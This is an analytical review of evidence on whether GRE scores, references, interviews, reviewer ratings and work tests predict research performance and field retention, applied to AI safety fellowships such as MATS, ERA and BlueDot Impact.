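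*Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* argues that studies like this one cannot show how low scorers would do, because selective programs admit hardly any. It makes the same objection to *Multi-institutional study of GRE scores as predictors of STEM PhD degree completion* (Petersen, Erenrich and colleagues, 2018), which covered four state universities. In that study, men who left without a PhD had a higher average quantitative score (742) than men who finished (723). Both averages are high, and collider bias could produce a reversal like this.

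A second Vanderbilt program recruited students from underrepresented groups and collected their GRE scores without using them in admissions. The scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile, but *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) still found no association between them and success in the PhD. So range restriction probably can't explain all the null results in biomedicine.

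A 1993 study of a psychology program that also ignored the GRE in admissions found the opposite. The students' GRE scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with their performance in courses on statistics, assessment and research methods. Both results fit the broader pattern, because this study measured coursework while the Vanderbilt study measured progress through a PhD.

### The dispute over physics

The best-known recent study of the GRE measures a different outcome, whether students finish their PhDs. *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups* (Miller, Zwickl et al., 2019) analyzed 3,962 students in 24 US physics programs. Its model predicted completion from undergraduate grades, three GRE scores, demographic information and the rank of the student's PhD program.

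Undergraduate grades were the only admissions criterion that was a statistically significant predictor of finishing for all students, for US students, and for US men and women separately. US students with a 4.0 grade average were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to finish than those with a 3.0. The Vanderbilt study implies a similar difference of about 16 points, with a wide margin of error.

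GRE scores seemed to be a weaker predictor of who would finish. US men at the 90th percentile on the quantitative test were 9 percentage points more likely to finish than those at the 10th, and for US women the difference was 12 points. The quantitative score was statistically significant in only two of the four groups, and the physics score in none. Miller and colleagues concluded that GRE scores don't identify who will finish, and that relying on them keeps women and some ethnic minorities out of physics. About a quarter of programs advertised a minimum physics score of around 700. Women were 20% of US test takers but only 11% of those who scored above that minimum.

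In *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, Weissman (2020) argues that the analysis hid a real effect, partly because the quantitative and physics scores are correlated (0.55). He compares this to predicting people's height from the sizes of their left and right shoes. Shoe size predicts height, but neither shoe looks significant because the model cannot separate their effects.

To see how this works, suppose that each score's estimated effect is 1.5 times its standard error. Neither is significant, since that normally requires about 1.96. But if the model overestimates the effect of one score, it tends to underestimate the other's. Miller and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.42 between the two estimates, so many of the errors cancel out when we add the effects together:

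standard error of the sum = √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.42) = 1.08

The combined effect is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, or 2.8 times its standard error, which is clearly significant. Using the actual estimates, Weissman calculated that the combined effect was about 4.5 times its standard error among all students. Among US students, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the combined score roughly doubles the odds of finishing. If 70% finish on average, the completion rate rises from about 62% to 77%, a slightly larger increase than for the same percentile range of undergraduate grades.

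He also objects to treating a lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect. The estimated effect of quantitative scores was larger for US women than for all students, but the group of women was too small for the result to reach significance, so Miller and colleagues reported no relationship for them.

The third objection is that comparing students only with others in similarly ranked programs introduces collider bias again, making low scores look less harmful than they are. A student with low scores who gets into a top program probably has excellent references or research experience.

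In *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access”*, Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2020) defended their findings with a new model that accounted for individual programs instead of rank tiers. The effect of the physics score hardly changed. But Weissman points out that this model makes even finer comparisons within programs, and that it drops the stronger quantitative score instead of combining the two scores.

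Weissman is right about the combined score, and his calculation uses the original team's numbers. The original data therefore don't support the claim that the GRE fails to predict who finishes a physics PhD. But the effect is modest, and finishing a PhD is a poor measure of research performance. Some students leave for good jobs, and some finish without doing much valuable research. A 10- to 12-week fellowship also takes less persistence than a degree that lasts about six years.

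### Does prestige reflect the person or the place?

In the physics data, students in the highest-ranked programs had about twice the odds of finishing as those in the lowest-ranked. Top programs may choose students who would have finished anywhere, but they may also help students finish, for example with better funding or supervision.

If students at top programs finish more often mainly because those programs select stronger students, controlling for program rank hides some of the GRE's predictive power, as Weissman argues. If top programs instead help students finish, leaving rank out would wrongly credit test scores with that help. Weissman thinks selection is the likelier explanation, partly because the model gave students from some minority groups much lower odds of finishing than others with the same grades, scores and program rank. This could happen if top programs had admitted some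 of these students to increase diversity, so that program rank overstated their chances of finishing. This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Physics Today's *The usefulness of GRE scores*, a letter criticizing the study, notes that the data can't show which explanation is right.

There is better evidence that where established scientists work affects how much they publish. *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of why scientists at prestigious US universities publish more. Using data on 78,000 faculty members in 25 disciplines, they compared matched pairs of mid-career researchers, one of whom moved to a university with more funded labor (paid researchers such as students and postdocs) and the other to a university with less. Funded labor explained the link between prestige and productivity, because it allowed larger research groups, which published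 more.

This design follows researchers as their surroundings change, so it separates opportunity from ability better than the others do. The separation is still imperfect, because a university may recruit someone who is already becoming more successful. The researchers in the study also ran research groups, while most fellowship applicants have only worked in them. But junior members of a large group may benefit too, since they have more colleagues to write papers with.

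The evidence on where applicants took their first degree is weaker. Mentors at Vanderbilt rated students from more selective colleges slightly higher overall (0.17 standard deviations per standard deviation of selectivity), but these students didn't publish more. *The art and science of selecting graduate students in the biomedical sciences* reports that undergraduate grades and the competitiveness of a student's college were the strongest predictors of passing the first year of doctoral courses at Boston University's medical school. Neither study can show whether such colleges teach students better or attract abler ones.

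Grades are ambiguous in the same way. *Undergraduate GPA does not predict success in PhD programs* argues that they can reflect whether a student had to work while studying. An applicant who earned a B average while holding a job may be as able as one who earned an A average without one.

To separate a prestigious university's effect from its students' ability, researchers can compare people who attended with people who were accepted but went elsewhere. If both groups later do equally good research, the university was mostly identifying ability. If those who attended do better, it probably gave them useful training or opportunities. A fellowship could ask applicants which other universities had accepted them, though it would need several cohorts to collect enough cases.

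MATS could learn something sooner from its existing data by comparing the evaluations of fellows from more and less prestigious universities who had similar publication records when they applied. If opportunity explains much of the difference in early output, the fellows from less prestigious universities should get better evaluations, because they achieved a similar record with less help.

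## Do references predict research performance?

A referee who supervised an applicant may know how much of a paper was the applicant's own work, which a publication list can't show. A study of biomedical PhD students provides some evidence that this knowledge is useful, since students whose referees had rated them more highly went on to publish somewhat more.

A reference provides three signals: who the referee is, how they rate the applicant, and what the letter says. The published MATS analyses cover only what kind of organization the referee works for. The evidence on ratings and letters comes from universities.

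### Referees from AI safety organizations

MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that in cohort 10.0, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those who did not. This was the largest gap for any type of referee, followed by the gap for referees in academic machine learning (11.3% against 7.1%). Among empirical applicants at stream review, having a referee at an AI safety organization predicted being ranked with an AUC of only 0.57. Requiring such a referee would have excluded 140 of the 189 applicants whom streams ranked.

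To see whether these referees predict performance, MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares the mentor evaluations of 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. It gives no standard deviations, but the middle half of that cohort's evaluations ran from 6.75 to 8.25, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 if they follow a bell curve. The standard error of each difference is then roughly

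1.1 × √(1/fellows with this type of referee + 1/fellows without)

| Referee's workplace | Fellows with | Average with | Average without | Difference | Estimated standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academia, other science and engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 | +0.52 | 0.39 |
| AI safety organization | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 | +0.33 | 0.25 |
| Academia, social science, humanities or policy | 10 | 7.44 | 7.44 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
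| Government or policy organization | 5 | 7.30 | 7.45 | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Other industry | 5 | 7.15 | 7.46 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| AI industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| Academia, machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 | −0.49 | 0.24 |

In its commentary, MATS highlights that fellows with a referee at an AI safety organization scored higher. That difference is 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. MATS doesn't mention that fellows with a referee in academic machine learning scored lower, although that difference is larger and about twice its standard error. Even so, if referees' workplaces were unrelated to performance, at least one of seven independent comparisons would show a difference that large relative to its standard error about a quarter of the time.

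The two differences may also overlap. Fellows had at most two referees, so those without one in academic machine learning were probably more likely to have one at an AI safety organization.

Even if the difference is real, it might not reflect better research, because fellows who have already worked at an AI safety organization probably start with more AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. If these fellows scored 0.66 points higher on those two ratings and the same on the other two, their average would be 0.33 points higher.

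MATS also tested whether having a referee at an AI safety organization improves predictions based on reviewers' central scores for applications. R² was 0.183 with or without it, and MATS concludes that the scores already capture most of the information. But this regression covers only 59 of the 86 fellows, and MATS doesn't say whether those with such a referee scored higher within that smaller group. With so few people, having such a referee could still predict a difference of about half a point in either direction.

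MATS lists the findings on AI safety referees among its most robust, but warns on the same page against reading too much into the cohort 9.0 comparison. That warning is justified, because although the result for admission is solid, the result for performance is too uncertain to guide selection.

### Prominent referees

A referee's reputation may matter more than their type of employer. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) studied 6,320 applications to a leading economics PhD program. Applicants whose referees had written for several people in the sample were more likely to enter a top-ten program, even after accounting for test scores and how strong the references were. These referees also tended to be more prominent. Among those who wrote five or more letters, 54% were in the top tenth of a ranking of economists, compared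 with 12% of those who wrote one.

Bai and colleagues argue that frequent referees are better judges, partly because their assessments rise more steeply with applicants' test scores. But test scores explained about 4% of the variation in assessments for both frequent and one-time referees, so the frequent referees' assessments didn't follow the scores any more closely.

They also cite a 2007 study by Grove and Wu, which found that economics students with more prominent referees published more in the long run. Prominent referees may choose better students, but they may also give their students better projects and introductions. These two effects are hard to separate, as they are with university prestige.

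### Ratings by former supervisors

The most useful study of referees' ratings is Hall, O'Connell and Cook (2017), *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications*. It followed 280 students who started biomedical PhDs at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010. Applicants normally named three referees, mostly former research supervisors, who rated them from 1 ("exceptional") to 5 ("below average").

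The researchers tested whether seven signals differed between students with different numbers of first-author papers, and between students who finished their PhD quickly, finished slowly or left without one. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the signal were unrelated to the outcome.

| Signal | Students | First-author papers | Completion and time taken |
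| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referees' ratings | 251 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| GRE quantitative | 280 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| GRE verbal | 280 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GRE writing | 280 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Undergraduate grades | 280 | 0.76 | 0.19 |
| Months of research experience | 280 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Faculty interview ratings | 142 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

Only referees' ratings were clearly associated with papers, and no signal was clearly associated with completion. The association between ratings and papers is still statistically significant, though narrowly, after a correction for testing seven signals, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007.

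Students with at least three first-author papers had an average rating of 1.60, where lower is better. The average was 1.93 for students who had only been co-authors and 1.82 for those with no papers, but only the difference between 1.60 and 1.93 was statistically significant. The 78 students with the best ratings published an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with 1.15 for the 62 whose ratings averaged 2 and 1.13 for the 38 with worse ratings. The best-rated students did not publish significantly more than the 73 students just below them, whose ratings averaged 1.67.

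These averages imply a correlation of about 0.2 between ratings and papers, with an interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. At that correlation, a student in the top half for ratings has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for papers. The correlation might be higher among all applicants, because the university had already used the references to choose these students.

Hall and colleagues conclude that people who have seen an applicant do research are the best judges of how much the applicant will publish. This is plausible, but the study doesn't show that referees are better judges than interviewers. It included only 142 interviewed students, so it would have missed a correlation of 0.2 at least a third of the time. The study is also a weak test of research experience, because nearly all the students had a lot of it.

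The economics data add some support. Bai and colleagues combined referees' ratings with features of their letters into a single score. Applicants who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of becoming an assistant professor at a top-ten department. After accounting for the rank of their PhD program, the figure was 1.4, while GRE scores were no longer a clear predictor. But only 52 people got such jobs, so these estimates are less certain than the small published standard errors suggest. The researchers also weighted the score to predict admission, so it measures how committees respond to references as well as what referees know.

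### What do the letters add?

Letters seem to be a weak predictor overall. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) combined studies of how letters relate to grades, performance ratings, degree completion and research output. According to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), letters weakly predicted outcomes and generally added little to test scores and grades, though they slightly improved predictions of who would complete a graduate degree. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that finishing a degree depends more on motivation, which a referee may have seen but a test can't measure.

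Most of these estimates combine only five or six studies, so they are imprecise. The studies also scored each letter numerically, while many admissions committees form a general impression. NeoAcademic recommends that programs score letters too, for example from 1 to 10, and average these scores with their other scores.

Certain statements may be more informative than the letter as a whole. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) compared letters for top graduates of a US military medical school with letters for those with the lowest grades. Very few features of the letters differed. Top graduates were more likely to have a letter that called them "the best" among their peers, or one from an employer or supervisor. Students with the lowest grades were more likely to have a letter with a comment that wasn't positive. These outcomes mostly reflect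 coursework, but the findings fit those from North Carolina, where the referees had usually supervised the students' research.

The strongest evidence that a particular statement in a reference predicts research performance comes from later in people's careers. *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) analyzed 6,362 letters for 2,227 new economics and finance PhDs applying for jobs. About 12% of the letters recommended the candidate to a top department. Such a recommendation was associated with 0.39 more papers in eight leading journals over the next few years, compared with an average of 0.16 papers per candidate. This estimate accounts for the candidate's field, whether they attended a top-ten program, and other factors.

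A fellowship should expect much less from its references, because referees for a new PhD have seen years of the candidate's research and may already have read the papers that later appear in those journals.

Hirtle and Kovner argue that strong letters also cause success, for example by leading to more interviews. If so, letters would predict success partly because employers believe them. To test this, they used each referee's tendency to write strong letters, which they assume is unrelated to the quality of that referee's students. The results barely changed. But more than half of the referees wrote only one letter in the sample, and many others probably wrote only a few. A referee with two outstanding students would look generous, so the test can't cleanly separate the effect of letters from the candidates' ability.

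### When every applicant is outstanding

Referees can know things that aren't in an application, such as whether the applicant noticed their own mistakes, or who came up with the idea for a paper. Research on hiring suggests this knowledge is valuable. Bai and colleagues cite experiments by Pallais and Sands in which workers referred by other workers performed better and were less likely to quit. In another experiment, by Beaman and colleagues, people were less likely to refer relatives when their own pay depended on how well their referral performed.

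Academic referees usually face no such penalty for exaggerating. In the economics applications, over half of the ratings placed the applicant in the top 5% of their peers or higher. *Promotion Letters: Current Problems and a Reform Proposal* argues that academic promotion letters have also become almost uniformly positive, though it relies on informal evidence because the letters are confidential.

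To see the effect of inflated ratings, suppose that referees' honest opinions correlate at 0.4 with performance, and that referees give the top rating to everyone above some level. The table shows how far each group's average performance would be from the overall average, in standard deviations.

| Share of applicants with the top rating | Those with the top rating | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
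| 10% | +0.70 | −0.08 |
| 50% | +0.32 | −0.32 |
| 90% | +0.08 | −0.70 |

A top rating is almost uninformative when referees give it to 90% of applicants. A lower rating is still a useful warning, as the comments about weaker medical students were. The North Carolina ratings were probably informative partly because referees had inflated them less. Only 31% of students were rated "exceptional" by at least two referees and at least "outstanding", the second-best rating, by the third.

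Inflation is a bigger problem when some referees exaggerate more than others, because a modest rating might then come from a strict referee. Bai and colleagues found that referees often gave the same applicant very different ratings. One remedy is to compare each rating with others by the same referee. In their study, this relative rating helped predict admission even after accounting for the rating itself, but they didn't separately test whether it predicted later research performance.

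MATS is well placed to try this because it sends referees its own questionnaire. It could ask how many people a referee has supervised and where the applicant ranks among them, then compare the answers with mentor evaluations. Referees could still exaggerate, but someone who recommends several applicants to the same program can't credibly call each of them the best.

### Differences by gender and origin

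Letters can also differ for reasons unrelated to ability. Hirtle and Kovner found that letters for Asian candidates were about 9% shorter than others and 30–40% less likely than those for white candidates to recommend a top department. Letters for women were about 10% less likely than those for men to recommend one. The gap for Asian candidates remained when the researchers compared letters by the same referee, but the gap for women was no longer clear.

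Evidence from other fields on how reference letters differ by gender is mixed. A 2016 study of 1,224 letters for geoscience postdocs found that women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one. Hirtle and Kovner cite a 2023 study of applicants to master's programs in data and computer science, which found that letters for women were longer, more specific and more positive. Those applicants are probably a closer match to applicants for AI safety fellowships than geoscience postdocs are.

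A difference in letters could reflect a real difference between candidates rather than bias. One test for bias is whether people from the affected group later do better than their letters suggest. In economics, the results conflict. Women were more likely than men with similar letters to get a job at a top-20 department, which suggests that their letters understated their ability, but they published about a third fewer papers in the top 100 journals. The publication gap may also reflect bias, if journals hold women's papers to higher standards. A fellowship that used mentor evaluations to measure later success would face the same problem if mentors shared the letter writers' biases.

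## Do interviews and reviewers' ratings predict research performance?

No AI safety program appears to have published a comparison of interview ratings with fellows' later performance. Evidence from ordinary hiring and psychology experiments favors interviews that ask everyone the same questions, and suggests that a free conversation can make forecasts worse. The evidence is better for reviewers' ratings of written applications, which modestly predicted mentor evaluations at MATS.

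### Central review scores at MATS

For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, MATS has reviewers' scores for each applicant's research independence, publication record, technical execution and AI safety motivation. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tests how well these four scores predict mentor evaluations, and compares them with a cheaper alternative. For the alternative, an LLM sorted the skills and topics in each applicant's résumé into three tiers, and MATS counted the items in each tier. "Familiar" meant that the applicant had come across a skill or topic, "applied" that they had used it in a project or job, and "expert" that they had substantial experience with it, such as publications.

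The table shows the R² for each set of predictors, with the adjusted R² in brackets. MATS gives only the unadjusted figures.

| Predictors | Cohort 8.0 (86 fellows) | Cohort 9.0 (59 fellows) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four reviewers' scores | 0.161 (0.12) | 0.183 (0.12) |
| Three résumé counts | 0.047 (0.01) | 0.064 (0.01) |
| All seven | 0.201 (0.13) | 0.212 (0.10) |

The reviewers' scores probably contain real information. If the four scores were unrelated to performance, an R² of at least 0.161 among 86 fellows would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, and one of at least 0.183 among 59 fellows about 2.5% of the time. Three unrelated counts would match the R² of the résumé counts at least a quarter of the time in each cohort. Adding the résumé counts to the reviewers' scores hardly changes the adjusted R² in cohort 8.0 and lowers it in cohort 9.0.

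An adjusted R² of 0.12 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, a fellow in the top half for reviewers' scores has about a 61% chance of being in the top half for mentor evaluations. In a new cohort, the same weights would probably account for 9% or 10% of the variation in mentor evaluations rather than 12%, because MATS chose the weights that best fitted these fellows.

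It isn't surprising that the counts did badly, since they don't reflect how hard each item was. Someone who spent two years on one difficult project may have fewer items on their résumé than someone who tried ten tools for a weekend each, but a reviewer can see that the project is more impressive.

However, this is a poor test of whether people judge applications better than an LLM does. In cohort 10.0, the LLM also graded research skills, technical execution and soft skills, and MATS didn't have those grades for the earlier cohorts. MATS warns against concluding that the 10.0 approach was worse than the 9.0 review. But it recommends keeping the LLM's fuller grades because the counts alone predicted so little. That doesn't follow, because nobody has checked how well the fuller grades predict mentor evaluations.

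MATS suggests running the full 10.0 rubric on the old applications, which would be cheap and informative. MATS would need to remove applicants' names first, because a recent LLM's training data may include papers that some of these fellows published after the program.

### Did reviewers score cohort 8.0 after the fact?

Reviewers who already know how fellows turned out may score their applications differently. For example, they might see a vague research proposal as ambitious if they know its author later wrote an excellent paper. The scores would then seem to predict performance partly because the reviewers already knew about it.

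This may have happened with cohort 8.0. According to MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, central review began only with 9.0, so reviewers probably added the central scores for 8.0 later, perhaps for an "8.0 validation summary" that MATS mentions elsewhere. MATS doesn't say when reviewers gave the scores or what they knew at the time.

Cohort 9.0 is the safer test because its central review was part of admissions. The adjusted R² is about the same in both cohorts, which is mildly reassuring, but the samples are small. Range restriction may also have lowered the figure for 9.0, because reviewers' scores influenced who got in. The comparison covers only 59 of the 93 fellows in cohort 9.0 who had a mentor evaluation, and these 59, who had complete data, may not be typical.

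Even in cohort 9.0, the scores may not predict research ability itself. Reviewers rated AI safety motivation, and mentors later rated mission alignment, which is much the same thing. MATS could test this by comparing each of the four scores with mentors' ratings of research execution alone.

### Ratings for an AI safety course

BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, has compared its reviewers' ratings with several outcomes. Reviewers for its March 2024 AI alignment course rated applications from "strong no" to "strong yes", based mostly on answers to three open questions. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) compares participants who received the top rating with the others.

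| Outcome | "Strong yes" | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facilitator picked them out as especially promising | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Missed at most one session | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in facilitators' picks was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If ratings were unrelated to all three outcomes, at least one of three independent comparisons would have a p-value of 0.04 or lower about one time in nine.

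The project is the outcome closest to research, since BlueDot rated one as high-quality only if it was novel, useful to others and well explained. Ratings barely predicted who would produce a high-quality project, but they may still be useful, for two reasons. First, the other participants had also been accepted, mostly with a "weak yes", so the comparison is weak evidence about the people BlueDot turned away. Second, Jones found in interviews that some of the strongest participants had senior jobs and little spare time, or skipped the project because they already did similar work. This would be less of a problem in a full-time fellowship.

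Jones sees another sign that the ratings worked. Applicants whom reviewers had rated "neutral" made up 25% of the course but only 20% of its "strong participants". However, BlueDot counted everyone with a "strong yes" as a strong participant, whatever they did on the course. Neutral applicants would therefore have been underrepresented even if reviewers had assigned the ratings at random.

Career stage seemed to predict who would submit a high-quality project better than the ratings did. Among PhD students, 27% submitted one, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. Jones planned to give PhD students priority in the next round. The gap may be due more to free time than to ability, and because he compared several groups, the largest difference probably overstates the true one.

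He also noticed that strong participants' applications were all clearly written. This is limited evidence, because he doesn't report how many of the other applications were as clear, and clear communication was one of the criteria for a high-quality project. He proposes having an LLM score old applications for writing quality, ideally checking the scores against an outcome other than the project. That would be a fairer test than rereading the applications of people known to have done well.

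### The research-taste test

Work samples let reviewers rate something closer to research than an application form. In MATS cohort 10.0, 393 empirical applicants took the research-taste test, in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations on the test, 28% of those who met them, 21% of those who came near and 12% of those who fell below.

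Streams chose whether to use the test, and those that did presumably looked at the results before ranking applicants, so the pattern may only show that mentors took the test into account. There is no evidence yet linking test results to performance, because mentors had not evaluated the cohort when MATS did the analysis.

The test may still turn out to be useful, because its scores were almost uncorrelated with the application composite (0.03) and so don't just duplicate it. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* also reports a correlation of 0.64 between the test's two parts. MATS takes this as a reason to consider dropping one, but two halves of a reliable test should also correlate. If both parts measure the same thing, dropping one would lower the test's reliability from about 0.78 to 0.64.

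Applicants for policy work took a writing test instead. In MATS's own table, the applicants that streams ranked had the same average (3.2) and median (3.5) scores as unranked applicants, although MATS says the ranked applicants scored visibly higher.

### Structured interviews

*Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a major review of selection methods, found that structured interviews were the best predictor of job performance. In a structured interview, everyone answers the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way, whereas in an unstructured one the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting.

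They also concluded that earlier reviews had overstated most methods' correlations with performance, typically by 0.10 to 0.20, because those reviews had corrected too heavily for range restriction. For example, a method with a reported correlation of 0.50 might really have one of 0.30 to 0.40, and so account for 9–16% of the variation in performance instead of 25%. Some personnel psychologists object that the new estimates depend on too many subjective decisions about when to correct, though their main concern is the lower figure for tests of mental ability.

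These results are for jobs in general, and research may be harder to predict. Interviewers can ask every applicant how they would investigate the same puzzling result, but they can't tell in half an hour whether someone will stay careful after two months of failed experiments. At the University of North Carolina, PhD students' interview ratings were not clearly related to how much they later published, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest relation.

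An interview's content probably matters as well as its structure. Yale's interview scores did not predict later engagement, while performance in LSE's group discussions predicted how well fellows contributed to later discussions. A research fellowship might therefore learn more by working through a real problem with applicants than by asking about their motivation.

The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which runs a summer research fellowship on AI and other large-scale risks, used structured interviews in 2023. *Hiring Retrospective* (OscarD, 2023) reports that ERA received 631 applications, interviewed 80 people for about half an hour each and accepted 31. Interview scores were somewhat positively correlated with application scores but changed the order of applicants considerably. OscarD says a very strong correlation would have been a reason to drop the interviews.

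But interviews would also change the order if their scores were random. ERA gave the application and the interview weights of 5 and 3. Suppose that the two scores are equally spread out and unrelated among the people interviewed, and that application scores have a correlation of 0.30 with performance. The correlation of the combined score with performance is then

(5 × 0.30 + 3 × interview's correlation with performance) / √(5² + 3²)

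If the interview's correlation is also 0.30, the combined score's correlation is 0.41. If the interview is pure noise, the combined score's correlation is only 0.26, and ERA would have chosen better without the interview. The interview reorders applicants just as much in both cases, so ERA could find out which is true only by comparing interview scores with how well fellows did.

### How conversation can make forecasts worse

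People seem to be poor at noticing when an interview gives them no useful information. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes experiments in which participants predicted other students' grade averages from background information, such as earlier grades. For some predictions, they also held an unstructured interview with the student. In one version, the student secretly answered questions at random.

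Participants formed their impressions just as confidently from random answers as from real ones. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, the ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent picture of a person. If an applicant says they are cautious and then describes a reckless decision, an interviewer may conclude that they are bold when it matters and miss the conflict between the answers.

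Interviews also made participants' predictions worse. The researchers attribute this to dilution, in which irrelevant details distract from useful facts. An hour-long interview is more vivid than a student's earlier grades, even though those grades are a good guide to their next ones.

People who only watched an interview were almost as prone to sensemaking as those who conducted it. In a further study, participants believed so strongly in the value of interviews that they preferred a random interview to none. Dana and colleagues recommend not using unstructured interviews for screening at all.

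This advice may be too strong for AI safety fellowships. The participants were predicting grades and already had an excellent predictor of them, so an interview could add little and could easily make their predictions less accurate. Fellowships have no equally good predictor of research performance. A mentor who has supervised many junior researchers may also ask better questions than a student would, such as why the applicant chose one experiment over another. The answers could reveal whether applicants understand the paper they submitted, which is becoming harder to judge from the paper itself.

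Mentors and applicants also use interviews to decide whether they want to work together, and applicants use them to learn about the project. A program can keep these conversations without letting them override the rest of the application. For example, it could have mentors score the application before meeting the applicant, then record a separate score for the interview. After a few cohorts, it would know whether the interviews had improved mentors' forecasts.

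### Several reviewers or one?

Research funders usually ask several experts to review each application. The US National Institutes of Health does this for its Kirschstein awards, which support people training to be researchers, but its staff and institute leaders have some discretion over who gets funded. Researchers who studied these awards found that reviewers' recommendations predicted high-quality science and independent research careers better than the officials' discretion did. However, an award can itself help someone's career.

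One advantage of using several reviewers is that their individual errors partly cancel out. If the ratings of any two reviewers have a correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose that two reviewers' ratings have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and that one reviewer's ratings have a correlation of 0.30 with performance. Averaging two reviewers' ratings raises the correlation with performance to 0.36, and averaging three raises it to 0.39. Adding more reviewers can't raise it above 0.47, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that reviewers share, such as overrating applicants from famous universities.

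Reviewers also have to work independently, since a second reviewer who has seen the first one's score adds less information. OscarD suggests a low-effort way to get some of the same benefit: have one person mark every applicant's answer to the first question, another mark every answer to the second, and so on. Several people then judge each applicant, and a brilliant first answer can't influence the marks for the rest. Because all applicants have the same markers, nobody is disadvantaged by getting a strict one.

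If each review took ten minutes, giving three full, independent reviews to each of the 2,203 applicants to MATS cohort 10.0 would take about 1,100 hours. MATS could save most of that time by adding reviewers only for applicants near the cutoff, where a more accurate score is most likely to change the decision.

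## What predicts who stays in AI safety research?

No AI safety program appears to have published a test of whether any admissions signal predicts who stays in the field. MATS has tested most of the likely signals, such as earlier involvement in AI safety, only against whether streams wanted the applicant. The share of fellows who stay is also uncertain. The usual estimate is about 80%, but it covers only alumni who answered a survey or list their fellowship on LinkedIn.

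### How many fellows stay?

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Only 46% of alumni responded. We can put limits on the true figure by assuming the worst and then the best about everyone else:

lowest = 0.46 × 78% = 36%

highest = 0.46 × 78% + 54% = 90%

The true figure is probably below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If half of the non-respondents had stayed, the figure would be 63%.

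MATS said in its call for summer 2026 applications that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. In a version posted to an academic mailing list, MATS applied the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. MATS did not explain in either version how it arrived at the figure.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* uses LinkedIn profiles rather than relying on volunteers. Its author looked up 647 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. The author extracted the data with AI tools, judged who counted without a formal definition, and calls the result directional. The sample includes some people who were still in a fellowship, which may raise the figure.

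The LinkedIn search has a problem similar to non-response, because it found only people who mention their fellowship. The author thinks these people make up a third to a half of all alumni, and found 218 of the 446 MATS alumni at the time. A commenter pointed out that people who leave AI safety may drop the fellowship from their profile, though some senior researchers may also remove it to avoid unwanted messages. The true share who stayed would be 27–40% if none of the missing alumni had stayed, and 90–93% if all of them had. The survey and the LinkedIn search both give roughly 80%, but this is only mildly reassuring, since both probably miss people who left.

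A later survey is even less helpful. MATS received 123 responses in the third quarter of 2025 and reports results by cohort for 106 of them. The table below combines fellows who stayed for the extension with those who did not.

| Cohort | Respondents | At an AI safety organization | At a frontier AI company | Received funding after MATS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
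| 5 | 10 | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 6 | 23 | 100% | 78% | 65% |
| 7 | 30 | 93% | 73% | 30% |
| 8 | 33 | 97% | 94% | 21% |

The employment columns can't both be right. They show that 95% of respondents overall worked at an AI safety organization and 81% at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic), so at least three quarters would have to be doing both. The commentary puts the share at AI safety organizations at 50–80% or more. The code may have counted anyone who answered a question about their employer as a yes.

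Nearly a third of these respondents were also from cohort 8, which ran in summer 2025. They had only just finished the program or were still in it, so their answers are weak evidence about who stays. MATS treats the survey as an upper bound.

### What counts as staying?

The 78% retention rate among respondents to the 2024 survey combines 49% who had a job or internship in alignment with 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Some independent researchers have a grant and a clear plan, but others may be filling time between job applications. If only jobs and internships count, the rate falls to 49%.

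In the LinkedIn data, 11% of all alumni went on to another fellowship (7% for MATS and 20% for ERA). These alumni were still in the field but hadn't yet found a long-term position in it.

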